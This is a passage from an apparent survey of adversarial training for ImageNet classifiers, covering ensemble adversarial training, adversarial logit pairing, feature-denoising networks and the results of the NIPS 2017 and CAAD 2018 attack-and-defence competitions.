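The source counts include the network being trained, so it supplied about a third of the attacks in the three-source version and a quarter in the four-source version. For testing, Tramèr and colleagues held out Inception v4, ResNet-101 (v2) and the original version of ResNet-50. These networks had supplied no training attacks, though they resembled some that had.

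There was also a theoretical argument for expecting robustness to carry over to new attacks. For a network trained on N examples from the source attacks, the following holds with probability at least 1 − η:

|training loss − expected loss under a new attack| ≤ D + 2R + O(√(ln(1/η)/N))

R measures how flexible the class of networks is and shrinks as N grows. D measures how differently the old and new attacks behave, by comparing how often any two networks give the same answer under each. If the new attack is much like the old ones, D is small and low training loss carries over to the new attack. Nobody can calculate D for an attack that does not yet exist, and Tramèr and colleagues thought formal guarantees were unattainable on ImageNet, so they relied on experiments.

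They made images with five attacks: FGSM, Step-LL, Step-LL with a random step, the basic iterative method and PGD. They ran each on the three held-out networks separately and on all three together, for 20 black-box tests. The table gives error rates in percent at ε = 16, with the highest of the 20 in the last column.

| Network | Training | Clean | Own Step-LL | Worst black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
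| Inception v3 | ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3 | single-step | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3 | ensemble, three sources | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3 | ensemble, four sources | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | ordinary | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | single-step | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | ensemble | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

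Compared with single-step training, ensemble training lowered the worst black-box error from 40.8% to 34.0% for Inception v3 and from 34.5% to 27.0% for Inception ResNet v2. Error on clean images rose by 1.6 and 0.4 percentage points, respectively. Each black-box figure is the error under the single most damaging attack, so an attacker who could choose a different attack for each image would cause more errors.

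Adding a fourth source lowered the worst black-box error by only 0.6 points, which could be chance in a test on 10,000 images, and raised the error under the network's own Step-LL attack by 13.3 points. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the main benefit came from separating the attack from the network being trained, and that more varied attacks added little.

Inception ResNet v2 had the lowest black-box error, but this is weak evidence that capacity helps. It was also more accurate on clean images and differed from Inception v3 in architecture as well as size.

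Inception v3 needed about 280 passes through the training images instead of 187, and Inception ResNet v2 trained for 175 passes, compared with about 160 for an ordinary version. Tramèr and colleagues attributed Inception v3's longer training to harder adversarial images and smaller minibatches. They had cut each machine's minibatch from 32 images to 16 so that all the networks would fit in memory. They did not compute the fixed networks' gradients in advance, which would have avoided this reduction and required less computation per minibatch than ordinary single-step training.

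Ensemble training also reduced the masking. Step-LL now reached 13% of the best loss on the three-source Inception v3 and 18% on the four-source one, close to the 19% for an ordinary network. Two gradient steps again did more damage than a random step followed by one gradient step. But informative gradients also help an attacker who knows the weights, and the networks were still about as vulnerable to white-box multi-step attacks as the network trained on its own Step-LL images.

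### The NIPS 2017 competition

A competition at the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference tested the method against attacks that other teams designed. Google Brain ran the competition, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. Teams submitted programs that either attacked images or classified them, and the attackers could not query the defences. The organizers set ε at 4, 8, 12 or 16 for each batch of 100 images, and each program had 500 seconds per batch. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks.

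The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 ranked first of 70 defences in the first development round, with a score of 95.3% against 89.9% for the runner-up. But the images were easier to classify than ImageNet's. The same network classified 97.9% of the clean images correctly, compared with 79.8% on ImageNet.

Tramèr and colleagues then released the network, which let other teams build on it and attack it with full knowledge of its weights. In the final round, the organizers ran it as a baseline among 107 defences. It came 56th with a score of 77.3%, and the most damaging attack left 1.9% of its answers correct. These figures partly reflect white-box attacks, so they do not measure how much black-box robustness it had lost.

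The winning untargeted attack computed its images using eight networks together, three of them ensemble-trained. At each step it combined the new gradient with a decaying sum of earlier ones, a technique called momentum. This keeps the attack from following features peculiar to one network, so its images transfer better. The attack fooled the defences 78.2% of the time, compared with 34.6% for the FGSM baseline.

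Many of the best defences used ensemble-trained networks too. The winning team's paper, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), describes four classifiers, two of them ensemble-trained, each with a separate network in front to remove the perturbation. This combination averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% under its worst attack. A defence that randomly altered images before passing them to the released network came 24th, with an average of 87.2%, but never fell below 53.6%. Since a real attacker would choose the most effective attack, the 24th-placed defence arguably offered better protection than the winner.

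### Stronger attacks

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested an ensemble-trained network against white-box targeted attacks of up to ten steps, with perturbations up to ε = 16. Its accuracy fell to 1.3%, about the same as after single-step training, so ensemble training gave essentially no protection against an attacker who knew the weights.

They also found a much stronger black-box attack. They trained a network on multi-step attacks with an extra penalty called logit pairing, then ran an iterative attack on it, aimed at random wrong classes. The resulting images lowered the ensemble-trained Inception v3's accuracy under black-box attack from 66.6% to 47.1%.

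Kannan and colleagues suspected that the source network's multi-step training made the attack strong, because earlier results on smaller datasets had suggested that adversarial images made using adversarially trained networks transfer better. Their result is also evidence against the hope, based on ordinary networks, that iterative attacks would transfer too poorly to threaten a black-box defence.

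Later attacks worked without an adversarially trained source network. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) smoothed the gradient across neighbouring pixels and combined this with momentum-style attacks on four normally trained networks. The best version of the attack fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average.

*Skip Connections Matter* (2020) described an attack that uses the structure of residual networks. For a block that outputs F(x) + x, backpropagation multiplies the gradient by 1 + F′(x). The attack replaces this factor with 1 + γF′(x), where γ is less than 1, so that a larger share of the gradient comes through the skip connection. The change needs no extra computation and seems to favour simple image features that different networks share.

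The researchers tested the idea by crafting attacks jointly on two residual networks and a DenseNet, a related design with many more skip connections. At ε = 16, ordinary PGD on these networks fooled the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 on 23.5% of images. Adding the modified gradient and the smoothing raised this to 77.8%. The same modified attack fooled the two ensemble-trained versions of Inception v3 on more than 85% of images.

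In a note added in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged the fall to 22%. They maintained that ensemble training still gave some protection against the newer attacks, but wrote that multi-step training, which by then worked on ImageNet, had superseded their results. Researchers still use the released networks as targets when developing transfer attacks, as in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025).

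## Multi-step training on ImageNet and adversarial logit pairing (2018)

Ensemble training had not stopped white-box multi-step attacks, so the natural remedy was to train on them, as Mądry and colleagues had done with small images. Kurakin and colleagues had tried this on ImageNet and failed. In 2018 Kannan and colleagues published the first results for PGD training on ImageNet. They also added a term to the loss, adversarial logit pairing, which seemed to raise white-box accuracy from 3.9% to 27.9%. Longer attacks later removed nearly all of that gain.

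### Training on ten-step attacks

Kannan and colleagues mainly used Inception v3, to compare their results with earlier work. Training ran on 50 active workers, each with one Nvidia P100 graphics processor, and every weight update used 1,600 images, as in 2016. One run took about six days, or 300 days on a single P100. Half of each minibatch was clean and half adversarial. The attacks took ten steps toward a chosen wrong class, so training needed about six times as much computation as ordinary training.

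The extra computation improved robustness very little. At ε = 16, the network classified 3.9% of images correctly under white-box attack, compared with about 1.5% for the best earlier method.

### What logit pairing penalizes

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a raw score called a logit. The network turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Adversarial training normally uses only the probability of the true label. If an attack makes a cat look like a dog to the network, training corrects the answer to "cat", but nothing in the loss connects the attacked picture with the particular photograph it came from. Kannan and colleagues supplied that connection by penalizing any difference between the two sets of logits. For one image, the loss is

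loss = ½ L(x, y) + ½ L(x′, y) + λ · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

Here f(x) and f(x′) are the logits for the clean image and its attacked version. The last term is the sum of the squared differences between them, and λ sets that term's weight.

Suppose there are three classes, and a clean photograph of a cat gets logits of 5 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "car". The probability of "cat" is then 95%. The table shows three possible outputs for the attacked version, and the pairing term for each before it is multiplied by λ.

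| Logits for cat, dog, car | Probability of "cat" | Loss on "cat" | Pairing term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 0 | 5% | 3.05 | 18 |
| 5, 0, 2 | 95% | 0.05 | 8 |
| 8, 5, 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 27 |

With logits of 2, 5 and 0, the attack has succeeded, and both the usual loss and the pairing term are large. With 5, 0 and 2, the logits for "dog" and "car" have swapped, but the network still assigns a high probability to "cat". The usual loss is as low as on the clean image, but the pairing term is 8. With 8, 5 and 3, every logit has risen by 3, which leaves the probabilities unchanged but produces the largest penalty of the three. Kannan and colleagues knew that the pairing term penalizes such uniform shifts and thought this might affect how the network learns.

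A network can also lower the pairing term without classifying any more images correctly. If it halves all its logits, the clean image gets 2.5, 1 and 0, and the successful attack gets 1, 2.5 and 0. The attack still works, but the pairing term has fallen from 18 to 4.5. The only drawback is lower confidence on the clean image, where the probability of "cat" drops from 95% to 77%.

### The reported gain

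Pairing raised Inception v3's white-box accuracy to 27.9% and its black-box accuracy from 36.5% to 47.1%, which matched ensemble training. Clean accuracy fell to 72%. Kannan and colleagues suggested that pairing pushes a network to base its logits on meaningful features, such as the position of a cat's ears, rather than on what the attack has added.

They also trained a ResNet-101 with pairing to see whether residual connections made a difference. Its accuracy was 30.2% under white-box attack, slightly higher than Inception v3's, but only 36.0% under black-box attack, compared with 46.7% for Inception v3 in the same comparison. These results don't clearly show that the deeper network was more robust.

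The attacks in these tests used at most 10 steps, whereas Kurakin and colleagues had used 20 at the same ε two years earlier.

### Attacks of up to 1,000 steps

Kannan and colleagues released their code and trained models. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran the released evaluation program and found that raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. At ε = 16, the network classified 0.6% of images correctly under targeted attack, and the attack produced its target class on 98.6% of images. Under untargeted attack, the network classified 0.1% correctly. An ordinary network also scored about 0% at this ε, so pairing had made the attack slower without making the network more robust.

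Engstrom and colleagues offered three explanations. One is that logit pairing changes the problem that training solves, because it lowers the loss on clean images as well as attacked ones, whereas Mądry and colleagues' formulation lowers it only on attacked images.

The training attacks were also targeted, so they did not maximize the loss on the true class. Athalye and colleagues had advised using targeted attacks for tests on ImageNet, but Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that this advice did not extend to training.

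The remaining explanation is gradient masking. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images, moving along the sign of the gradient and along a random direction. Around some images, the paired network had a bumpier loss surface than an ordinary network, with a low region close to the image, so PGD needed more steps to succeed. They had measurements only for this explanation. The other two came from comparing formulas, and they did not train new networks to test them.

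In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said the published figures came from different, unreleased models, which they were still investigating when Engstrom and colleagues wrote. The objection has some merit, because the attacked network differed in several ways from the one behind the 27.9% figure. According to Engstrom and colleagues' code page, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, it was a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet pictures reduced to 64×64 pixels. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) also pointed out in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that it was trained with adversarial images only in the pairing term, not in the classification loss. Kannan and colleagues had mainly recommended combining pairing with PGD training.

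The pairing paper seems to have remained a preprint. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, cited it as a NIPS 2018 conference paper, while noting that its claimed robustness was "subject to controversy". But ML Anthology's list of publications by Alexey Kurakin, one of the three researchers, includes two other conference papers from 2018 and not this one. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, still cited it as a preprint.

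### Pairing with and without adversarial training

Mosbach and colleagues tested the recommended combination on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64×64 images. They trained their own 50-layer residual networks on ten-step targeted attacks, then evaluated them against a ten-step attack and a much stronger one that took 400 larger steps from each of 100 random starting points. The table gives accuracy in percent at ε = 16.

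| Images in the classification loss | Pairing | Clean | 10 steps | 400 steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | no | 53.0 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| clean | yes | 53.5 | 17.2 | 0.8 |
| half adversarial | no | 46.3 | 25.1 | 9.4 |
| half adversarial | yes | 45.2 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| all adversarial | no | 41.2 | 25.5 | 16.3 |
| all adversarial | yes | 37.0 | 25.4 | 16.5 |

With only clean images in the classification loss, pairing gave no real robustness, which agrees with Engstrom and colleagues' result. When half the images were adversarial, pairing raised accuracy under the strong attack by 4.1 points. Sampling error from using 1,000 test images would not easily explain a gain that large, though each figure comes from a single training run. When all the images were adversarial, pairing raised accuracy under the strong attack by 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2. The four adversarially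 trained networks were within 1.2 points of one another on the ten-step test, but seven points apart under the strong attack.

Mosbach and colleagues also attacked a Tiny ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released, reducing its accuracy from 31.8% to 3.6%. In further experiments, they found that training on untargeted attacks gave higher robust accuracy, as Engstrom and colleagues had suspected.

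Pairing did better on the smaller datasets. On MNIST, a network trained with pairing and only clean images in its classification loss kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, about the same as PGD training without pairing. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 16, such a network kept 10.7%, compared with 7.3% for training on half adversarial images. The same loss can therefore produce a robust network on simple images and fail on more varied ones, so success on small datasets is a poor guide to ImageNet.

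Kannan and colleagues had also proposed two methods that need much less computation because they train without adversarial images. Clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits of randomly paired clean images, even if the images show different things. Logit squeezing penalizes large logits. Both methods add random noise to the training images. On MNIST, Kannan and colleagues reported 86.4% robust accuracy for logit squeezing, compared with 93.2% for PGD training. They hoped that such methods would lead to defences that added almost no computation.

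Mosbach and colleagues trained their own networks because the originals had not been released. Under a standard 40-step attack, their MNIST network trained with logit squeezing kept 70.6% accuracy. More and larger steps lowered this to 39.0%, and repeating the attack from 10,000 random starting points lowered it to 5.0%. The accuracy of their network trained with clean logit pairing fell from 62.4% to 4.1%. The large effect of restarts is a sign of a distorted loss surface, since restarts had made little difference on Mądry and colleagues' robust networks. A tuned PGD attack also lowered accuracy more than SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at many nearby points, so avoiding the network's own gradients was not enough to expose the problem.

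### Ten training steps and thirty

Xie and Yuille did not have the unreleased ImageNet models, so they followed the published training recipe, first training a ResNet-101 with nearly the original settings. Its accuracy was 38.1% under PGD-10, somewhat above the original 30.2%, but only 2.1% under PGD-2000. Engstrom and colleagues had found the same weakness in the released model. This makes it unlikely that the published figures for the unreleased models reflected real robustness.

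Xie and Yuille then changed one setting at a time until the setup matched their own training system, which ran on 128 GPUs. They changed the learning rate and its schedule, the optimizer, the starting point of the training attacks, the number of GPUs and the network. As long as the training attacks took ten steps, accuracy under PGD-2000 stayed between 0.7% and 3.3%. With 30 steps and a ResNet-152, accuracy reached 23.0%.

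The deeper network does not explain this rise, because a ResNet-152 trained with logit pairing on ten-step attacks had scored 3.3%. The following results give the accuracy, in percent, of ResNet-152 models trained on clean and adversarial images together and tested at ε = 16.

| Training attack | With pairing, PGD-10 | With pairing, PGD-2000 | Without pairing, PGD-10 | Without pairing, PGD-2000 |
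|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps of 4 | 49.6 | 0.3 | 41.5 | 0.0 |
| 10 steps of 2 | 47.3 | 3.3 | 56.6 | 3.2 |
| 20 steps of 1 | 50.1 | 19.2 | 55.9 | 13.6 |
| 30 steps of 1 | 48.8 | 23.0 | 56.2 | 20.9 |

The step size changed along with the number of steps. Five steps of 4, ten of 2 and twenty of 1 can all move a pixel value by 20 levels in total, so these three attacks differ only in how finely they divide that distance. Going from ten steps to twenty raised accuracy with pairing from 3.3% to 19.2%, or 15.9 of the 19.7 points gained. Going from twenty to thirty left the step size at 1 and added the other 3.8 points. Most of the measured gain therefore came from taking more and finer steps together, and only a small part from adding steps alone. Xie and Yuille did not report a test of twenty steps of 2, which would have separated the two effects.

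Finer steps might matter because a coarse attack can jump over a narrow region of high loss. A network trained against such an attack can stay vulnerable in those regions, and an attacker who takes steps of 1 will find them. This explanation would fit the bumpy loss surfaces that Engstrom and colleagues plotted, but none of these studies tested it directly.

However, when Xie and Yuille left out the clean images, a ResNet-152 trained on the same ten-step attacks kept 36.8% accuracy under PGD-2000, so these attacks were not too weak in every setting. The original method most likely failed because it combined coarse training attacks with clean images. That supports Engstrom and colleagues' explanation based on clean images. Their point about targeted training attacks seems less important here because Xie and Yuille trained all their networks on targeted attacks, although they also used targeted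 attacks in their tests.

Pairing itself contributed little. With 30 training steps, it raised accuracy under PGD-2000 by 2.1 points and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 73.5%. The 23.0% accuracy under PGD-2000 is probably still too high, since accuracy was 27.3% at 500 attack steps and kept falling up to 2,000.

Kannan and colleagues had reported that pairing raised accuracy under short attacks from 3.9% to 27.9%, but in the re-implementation with ten training steps, it lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 56.6% to 47.3%. Although the networks and the exact test attacks differed, the original PGD training without pairing had evidently performed far below what was possible. Xie and colleagues had already reached 49.7% under PGD-10 with a ResNet-101 that used no pairing.

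### Related losses since 2018

Researchers have continued to study losses that encourage similar outputs for clean and adversarial images. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) also found that logit pairing increased robustness but reduced clean accuracy. It argues that matching the logits exactly is unreasonable if clean and adversarial images come from different distributions, and it instead proposes a term based on the relative sizes of the logits.

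TRADES, a widely used method from 2019, has a similar design. It trains on the usual loss for clean images plus a penalty on the difference between the predicted probabilities for clean and attacked images. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) called logit pairing "an abandoned approach" and asked whether TRADES has the same problem. They trained two CIFAR-100 networks with identical settings and different random seeds. One kept 24.4% accuracy under PGD-10 and 20.3% under AutoAttack. The other kept 28.7% under PGD-10 but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. Seven of ten training runs with these settings showed signs of gradient masking.

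Li and colleagues attribute the masking to the penalty on differences between outputs, because its gradient spiked when the masking began. But when they doubled the penalty's weight, none of ten runs showed masking, and when they cut it to a third, all ten did. The masking therefore seems to come at least partly from giving the penalty too little weight relative to the loss on clean images.

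## Feature-denoising networks trained on 128 GPUs (2018)

After logit pairing failed, no ImageNet network could yet withstand long white-box attacks. At the end of 2018, Xie and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and Facebook AI Research published networks that kept up to 42.6% accuracy under PGD-2000 at ε = 16. They combined PGD training on a very large scale with a new kind of block meant to remove noise from a network's internal features. Most of the robustness came from the training, although the paper's title refers to the blocks.

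### How small changes grow inside a network

Each filter in a convolution produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. Xie and colleagues compared feature maps from the middle of an ordinary ResNet-50 for clean and attacked versions of the same photographs. The attack budget ε limits how much each pixel can change, but not how much the features can change as a result. In one example, an attack at ε = 16 led the network to label a digital clock as a space heater. The feature map for the clean photograph was active mainly in the parts that matter for recognizing the object, while the map for the attacked one was also active across irrelevant regions.

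The winners of the NIPS 2017 defence track had already measured this growth, in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. For an altered image x′ and its clean original x, they computed the relative change at each layer l:

E_l = ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

Here f_l is the output of layer l, so a value of 0.1 means the features changed by a tenth of their size. The team had first tried cleaning attacked images pixel by pixel before passing them to Inception v3. At ε = 16, their denoiser removed 62% of the pixel-level difference, yet Inception v3 classified only 13.8% of the cleaned images correctly, compared with 14.4% without the denoiser. The remaining change grew from layer to layer, and at the top of the network it was close to that from uncleaned adversarial images and much larger than that from random noise. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues'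 linear explanation of adversarial examples.

The 2017 team responded by training their denoiser to match the network's high-level features or outputs instead of the pixels. Xie and colleagues moved the denoising into the network. They had no measurement showing that this made the features less noisy. Adding a block changes the scale of all the features in a network, so they found it hard to compare noise levels between networks. They relied on pictures as evidence of the noise and on accuracy figures to show that the blocks helped.

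### The denoising block

The best version of the block uses non-local means, an old method for cleaning photographs. It replaces each pixel with an average over the whole image, in which similar places count for more. Wang, Girshick and colleagues (2017), in *Non-local Neural Networks*, had turned the method into a network layer for classifying videos. Their layer first transforms the features with learned weights and then averages the results. Xie and colleagues averaged the features directly:

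y_i = (1/C) · Σ_j f(x_i, x_j) · x_j

Here x_i is the list of feature values at position i, one for each channel (that is, for each feature map), and the sum runs over all positions j. The function f sets the weights and C normalizes them. In the "Gaussian" version,

f(x_i, x_j) = exp( θ(x_i) · φ(x_j) / √d ), with C = Σ_j f(x_i, x_j)

where d is the number of channels, and θ and φ are learned transformations that the network applies before comparing two positions. As Wang and colleagues pointed out, weights of this form are the same as those in self-attention, the operation at the centre of the transformer networks used for translation.

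Suppose a map has three positions and two channels. The first channel responds to the digits of a clock, which cover positions 1 and 2. The attack has added a false response of 1 to the second channel at position 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let θ and φ leave the features unchanged. The weights for position 1 are then as follows.

| Position | Features | Dot product with position 1 | f | Weight |
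|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 5 | 34.3 | 0.66 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 4 | 16.9 | 0.32 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

The new value is 0.66 × 2 + 0.32 × 2 = 1.96 in the first channel and 0.66 × 1 = 0.66 in the second. The digit response hardly changes because position 2 shares it, while the false response shrinks by a third. A plain average of the three positions would give 1.33 and 0.33, which removes more of the noise but also a third of the signal.

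Averaging can destroy useful detail, so the block does not simply replace its input. It passes y through a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position using the same learned weights W everywhere, and a skip connection then adds the original features back:

z_i = x_i + W · y_i

If W leaves y unchanged, position 1 in the example ends with a true response of 3.96 and a false response of 1.66. The false response is now 42% of the true one, down from 50%. W is set during training and determines how much of the denoised version is mixed in.

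Xie and colleagues also tried a simpler "dot-product" version, in which f is x_i · x_j and C is the number of positions. Its weights need not add up to 1 (in the example they add up to 3), but it has no parameters. Three other versions used only a 3×3 neighbourhood: a bilateral filter (a local form of the weighted average), a plain mean, and a median.

A residual network arranges its blocks in four groups, with smaller feature maps in each successive group. The standard design placed one denoising block at the end of each group. For an input of 224×224 pixels, the maps in the first group have 56×56 = 3,136 positions, so a non-local block there compares about 9.8 million pairs. A typical convolution combines each position only with its immediate neighbours.

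Every operation in a feature-denoising block has a usable gradient, unlike the steps in some pixel-cleaning defences that Athalye and colleagues had broken. A white-box attacker can therefore compute gradients through the block and tailor the perturbation to it.

### The training system

Training followed Mądry and colleagues' formulation, so each weight update used only adversarial images. For every image in a minibatch, the program picked a wrong class at random and ran PGD-30 toward it, with ε = 16 and steps of one brightness level. The attack started from the clean images in 20% of the minibatches and from random points within ε of them in the rest.

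Each of the 128 Nvidia V100 GPUs handled 32 images at a time, for a minibatch of 4,096. A run took 110 epochs, or about 34,400 weight updates, and the learning rate fell tenfold at epochs 35, 70 and 95. Label smoothing gave the true class a target probability of about 0.9 and spread the rest evenly over all the classes. Each image went through 30 attack steps and one training step per epoch, so a run needed about 4.4 billion forward-backward passes.

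This took about 38 hours for ResNet-101 and 52 hours for ResNet-152, both without denoising blocks. On 128 GPUs, 52 hours is 6,656 GPU-hours, or 277 days on a single V100. Kannan and colleagues had used 300 days of GPU time for a run on the older, slower P100, so the two projects used similar amounts of GPU time. Using more GPUs mainly shortened the training time, from six days to about two.

### What the training achieved and what the blocks added

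The white-box tests attacked all 50,000 validation images with PGD, which started from a random point and targeted random wrong classes. Xie and colleagues also tried FGSM, its iterative form and a version with momentum, and found PGD the strongest. The table gives the adversarially trained networks' accuracy in percent at ε = 16.

| Network | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.3 | 52.5 | 39.2 |
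| ResNet-152 with four Gaussian blocks | 65.3 | 55.7 | 42.6 |

The previous best result under a ten-step attack was 27.9%, reported for logit pairing on Inception v3, so the full system gained 27.8 points. A plain ResNet-101 reached 49.7%, which accounts for 21.8 of those points. The 51 extra layers of ResNet-152 added 2.8, and the four denoising blocks added 3.2.

The first of these gains reflects changes to both the network and the training. But Kannan and colleagues' ResNet-101 had scored 30.2%, so most of the gain remains when the depth is the same. The extra layers added 2.8 points, whereas in ordinary training He and colleagues had gained only 0.3 points by going from 101 layers to 152.

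The network with denoising blocks remained robust under long attacks. Its accuracy fell 10.2 points when the attack went from 10 steps to 100, and only 2.9 more when it went from 100 to 2,000.

A gain of about three points is far too large to come from sampling error on 50,000 images. Differences between training runs are harder to rule out, because Xie and colleagues reported no repeated runs of adversarial training. Gains at least as large are also possible without new blocks. Xie and Yuille later gained 3.0 points under PGD-2000 by making batch normalization behave the same way in training and testing.

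### Tests of the block's parts

Xie and colleagues used two controls to check whether the denoising blocks helped simply by adding capacity to the network. One network had four ordinary residual blocks in place of the denoising blocks, which made it a ResNet-164. Another had four "empty" blocks, each with the 1×1 convolution and skip connection but no denoising operation. An empty block has exactly as many parameters as a block with a mean, median or dot-product filter.

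Under PGD with up to 100 steps, every version of the denoising block did better than both controls and the plain ResNet-152. The four ordinary blocks helped somewhat. The Gaussian version was the best, but only marginally better than the dot-product version, so its extra parameters contributed little. Even the plain mean filter helped, which surprised Xie and colleagues because it smooths away signal along with noise.

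These controls are good evidence that the filters do something a few extra weights do not, but weaker evidence that they work by removing adversarial noise. A filter that averages over neighbouring positions also changes what later layers can learn, and accuracy figures alone cannot separate the two effects.

Removing the 1×1 convolution from the denoising block reduced accuracy from 55.7% to 52.1% under PGD-10 and from 45.5% to 36.8% under PGD-100. The plain ResNet-152 had kept 39.2% even under PGD-2000, so denoising without the convolution was worse than no denoising. Without the skip connection, training was unstable and the loss did not fall. The filter therefore helps only when the network can learn how to combine the filtered features with the original ones.

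### Ordinary training and clean accuracy

After ordinary training on clean images, the denoising blocks made almost no difference to accuracy. ResNet-152 alone reached between 78.87% and 78.96% in three runs. Adding four blocks of any kind, including ordinary and empty ones, changed accuracy by −0.12 to +0.17 points, and the Gaussian blocks reached 79.08%. Xie and colleagues took this as a sign that denoising blocks are especially suited to adversarial images, since only those have the noise the blocks are meant to remove.

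But after adversarial training, the blocks also raised accuracy on clean images from 62.32% to 65.30%, almost as much as they raised it under attack. Kurakin and colleagues' ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy rose only from 0.63 to 0.65 under PGD-2000. If robust accuracy had risen only in proportion to clean accuracy, it would still have gained 1.9 of the 3.4 points.

Another explanation is that adversarial training is a harder task, for which ResNet-152 is still too small, so a useful addition improves its accuracy on every kind of image. One of Xie and colleagues' results supports this. In ordinary training, non-local blocks raised the accuracy of the smaller ResNet-50 by 0.7 points but did almost nothing for ResNet-152. Both explanations can be true, because the controls show that adding a denoising block to a network of this size helps more than adding an ordinary one.

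Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 16.6 points for the plain ResNet-152 and by 13.8 points for the network with denoising blocks. By comparison, Inception v3 lost less than one point after single-step adversarial training.

### Tests by other researchers

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tested a released feature-denoising network alongside seven other ImageNet classifiers, including an ensemble-trained and a logit-paired one. On the 1,000 validation images used, the denoising network had 64.3% clean accuracy. It did better than all the others under untargeted white-box attacks, which Dong and colleagues credited to PGD training. The benchmark could not measure what the denoising blocks contributed, because none of the other seven was a PGD-trained network of the same design without them.

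Dong and colleagues also tested attackers who see only a classifier's outputs and search for an adversarial image by trial and error. Against these attackers, two defences that randomly alter the input did better in most cases. They attributed this to the random outputs, which mislead the search.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) directly compares ResNet-152s trained for the paper with and without denoising blocks, at the smaller budget of ε = 4 and with a smoother activation function. Under an untargeted attack, accuracy was 38.9% with the blocks and 39.7% without them. Clean accuracy was also nearly the same, at 69.7% and 69.2% respectively. The test showed no sign of the three-point gain found at ε = 16, though with only 1,000 images it could have missed a small one.

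The same experimenters attacked the published ε = 16 networks. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 7.5% with denoising blocks and 6.3% without them, so the accuracy figures around 40% hold only for attacks aimed at a random class. An attack of that kind produced its target class on 38.0% of images with the blocks and 40.0% without them. The networks with blocks did slightly better in both tests, but the differences are too small to establish with 1,000 images.

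### Black-box attacks

For black-box tests, Xie and colleagues used the five best attacks from the NIPS 2017 competition, whose code was public. They set ε = 32, twice the value used in training. They counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five attacks, a rule that Goodfellow had recommended and that they called "all-or-nothing".

| Defence | Accuracy (%) |
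|---|---|
| Winner of the 2017 defence track | 0.04 |
| The same, without its two worst attacks | 13.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 43.1 |
| ResNet-152 with four empty blocks | 44.1 |
| ResNet-152 with four local filters (mean, median or bilateral) | 43.6 to 44.4 |
| ResNet-152 with four dot-product blocks | 46.2 |
| ResNet-152 with four Gaussian blocks | 46.4 |
| ResNet-152 with a Gaussian block after every residual block | 49.5 |

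The 2017 winner, which had averaged 95.3% in that competition, withstood all five attacks on only about 20 of the 50,000 images (0.04%). PGD training alone raised this share to 43.1%. Local filters did no better than empty blocks against these attacks, although they had helped against white-box attacks. Non-local filters added about two points, which suggests that the benefit came from comparing distant parts of the image.

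The last network in the table had 50 denoising blocks. To make training feasible, Xie and colleagues compared each position with a reduced map that had a quarter as many positions, a shortcut that Wang and colleagues had introduced. The network beat the plain network by 6.4 points, but it also had 50 additional convolutions. Xie and colleagues reported no version with 50 empty blocks, so how much of the gain came from denoising is unknown.

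### The CAAD 2018 competition

Xie and colleagues also entered the 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD), a successor to the NIPS contest with nearly the same rules. *CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018) describes the contest from the perspective of a rival team, which won both attack tracks and came third in defence. The organizers fixed ε at 32, twice the earlier maximum, and allowed one second per image instead of five, on a faster GPU.

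The defence track applied the all-or-nothing rule to 48 attacks that the defenders had not seen, on a secret set of images similar to ImageNet's. This rule becomes very strict as the number of attacks grows. A defence that withstood each attack on 95% of images would score about 9% if the attacks succeeded independently, and 95% only if they all succeeded on the same images.

Xie and colleagues won with 50.6%, against 40.8% for second place. All the other teams scored below 10%, and many scored below 1%. The winning entry was a ResNeXt-101, a residual network whose blocks run many narrow convolutions in parallel, with a denoising block after every residual block. It was a single network that processed each image once, while several leading entries in the 2017 contest had combined multiple networks.

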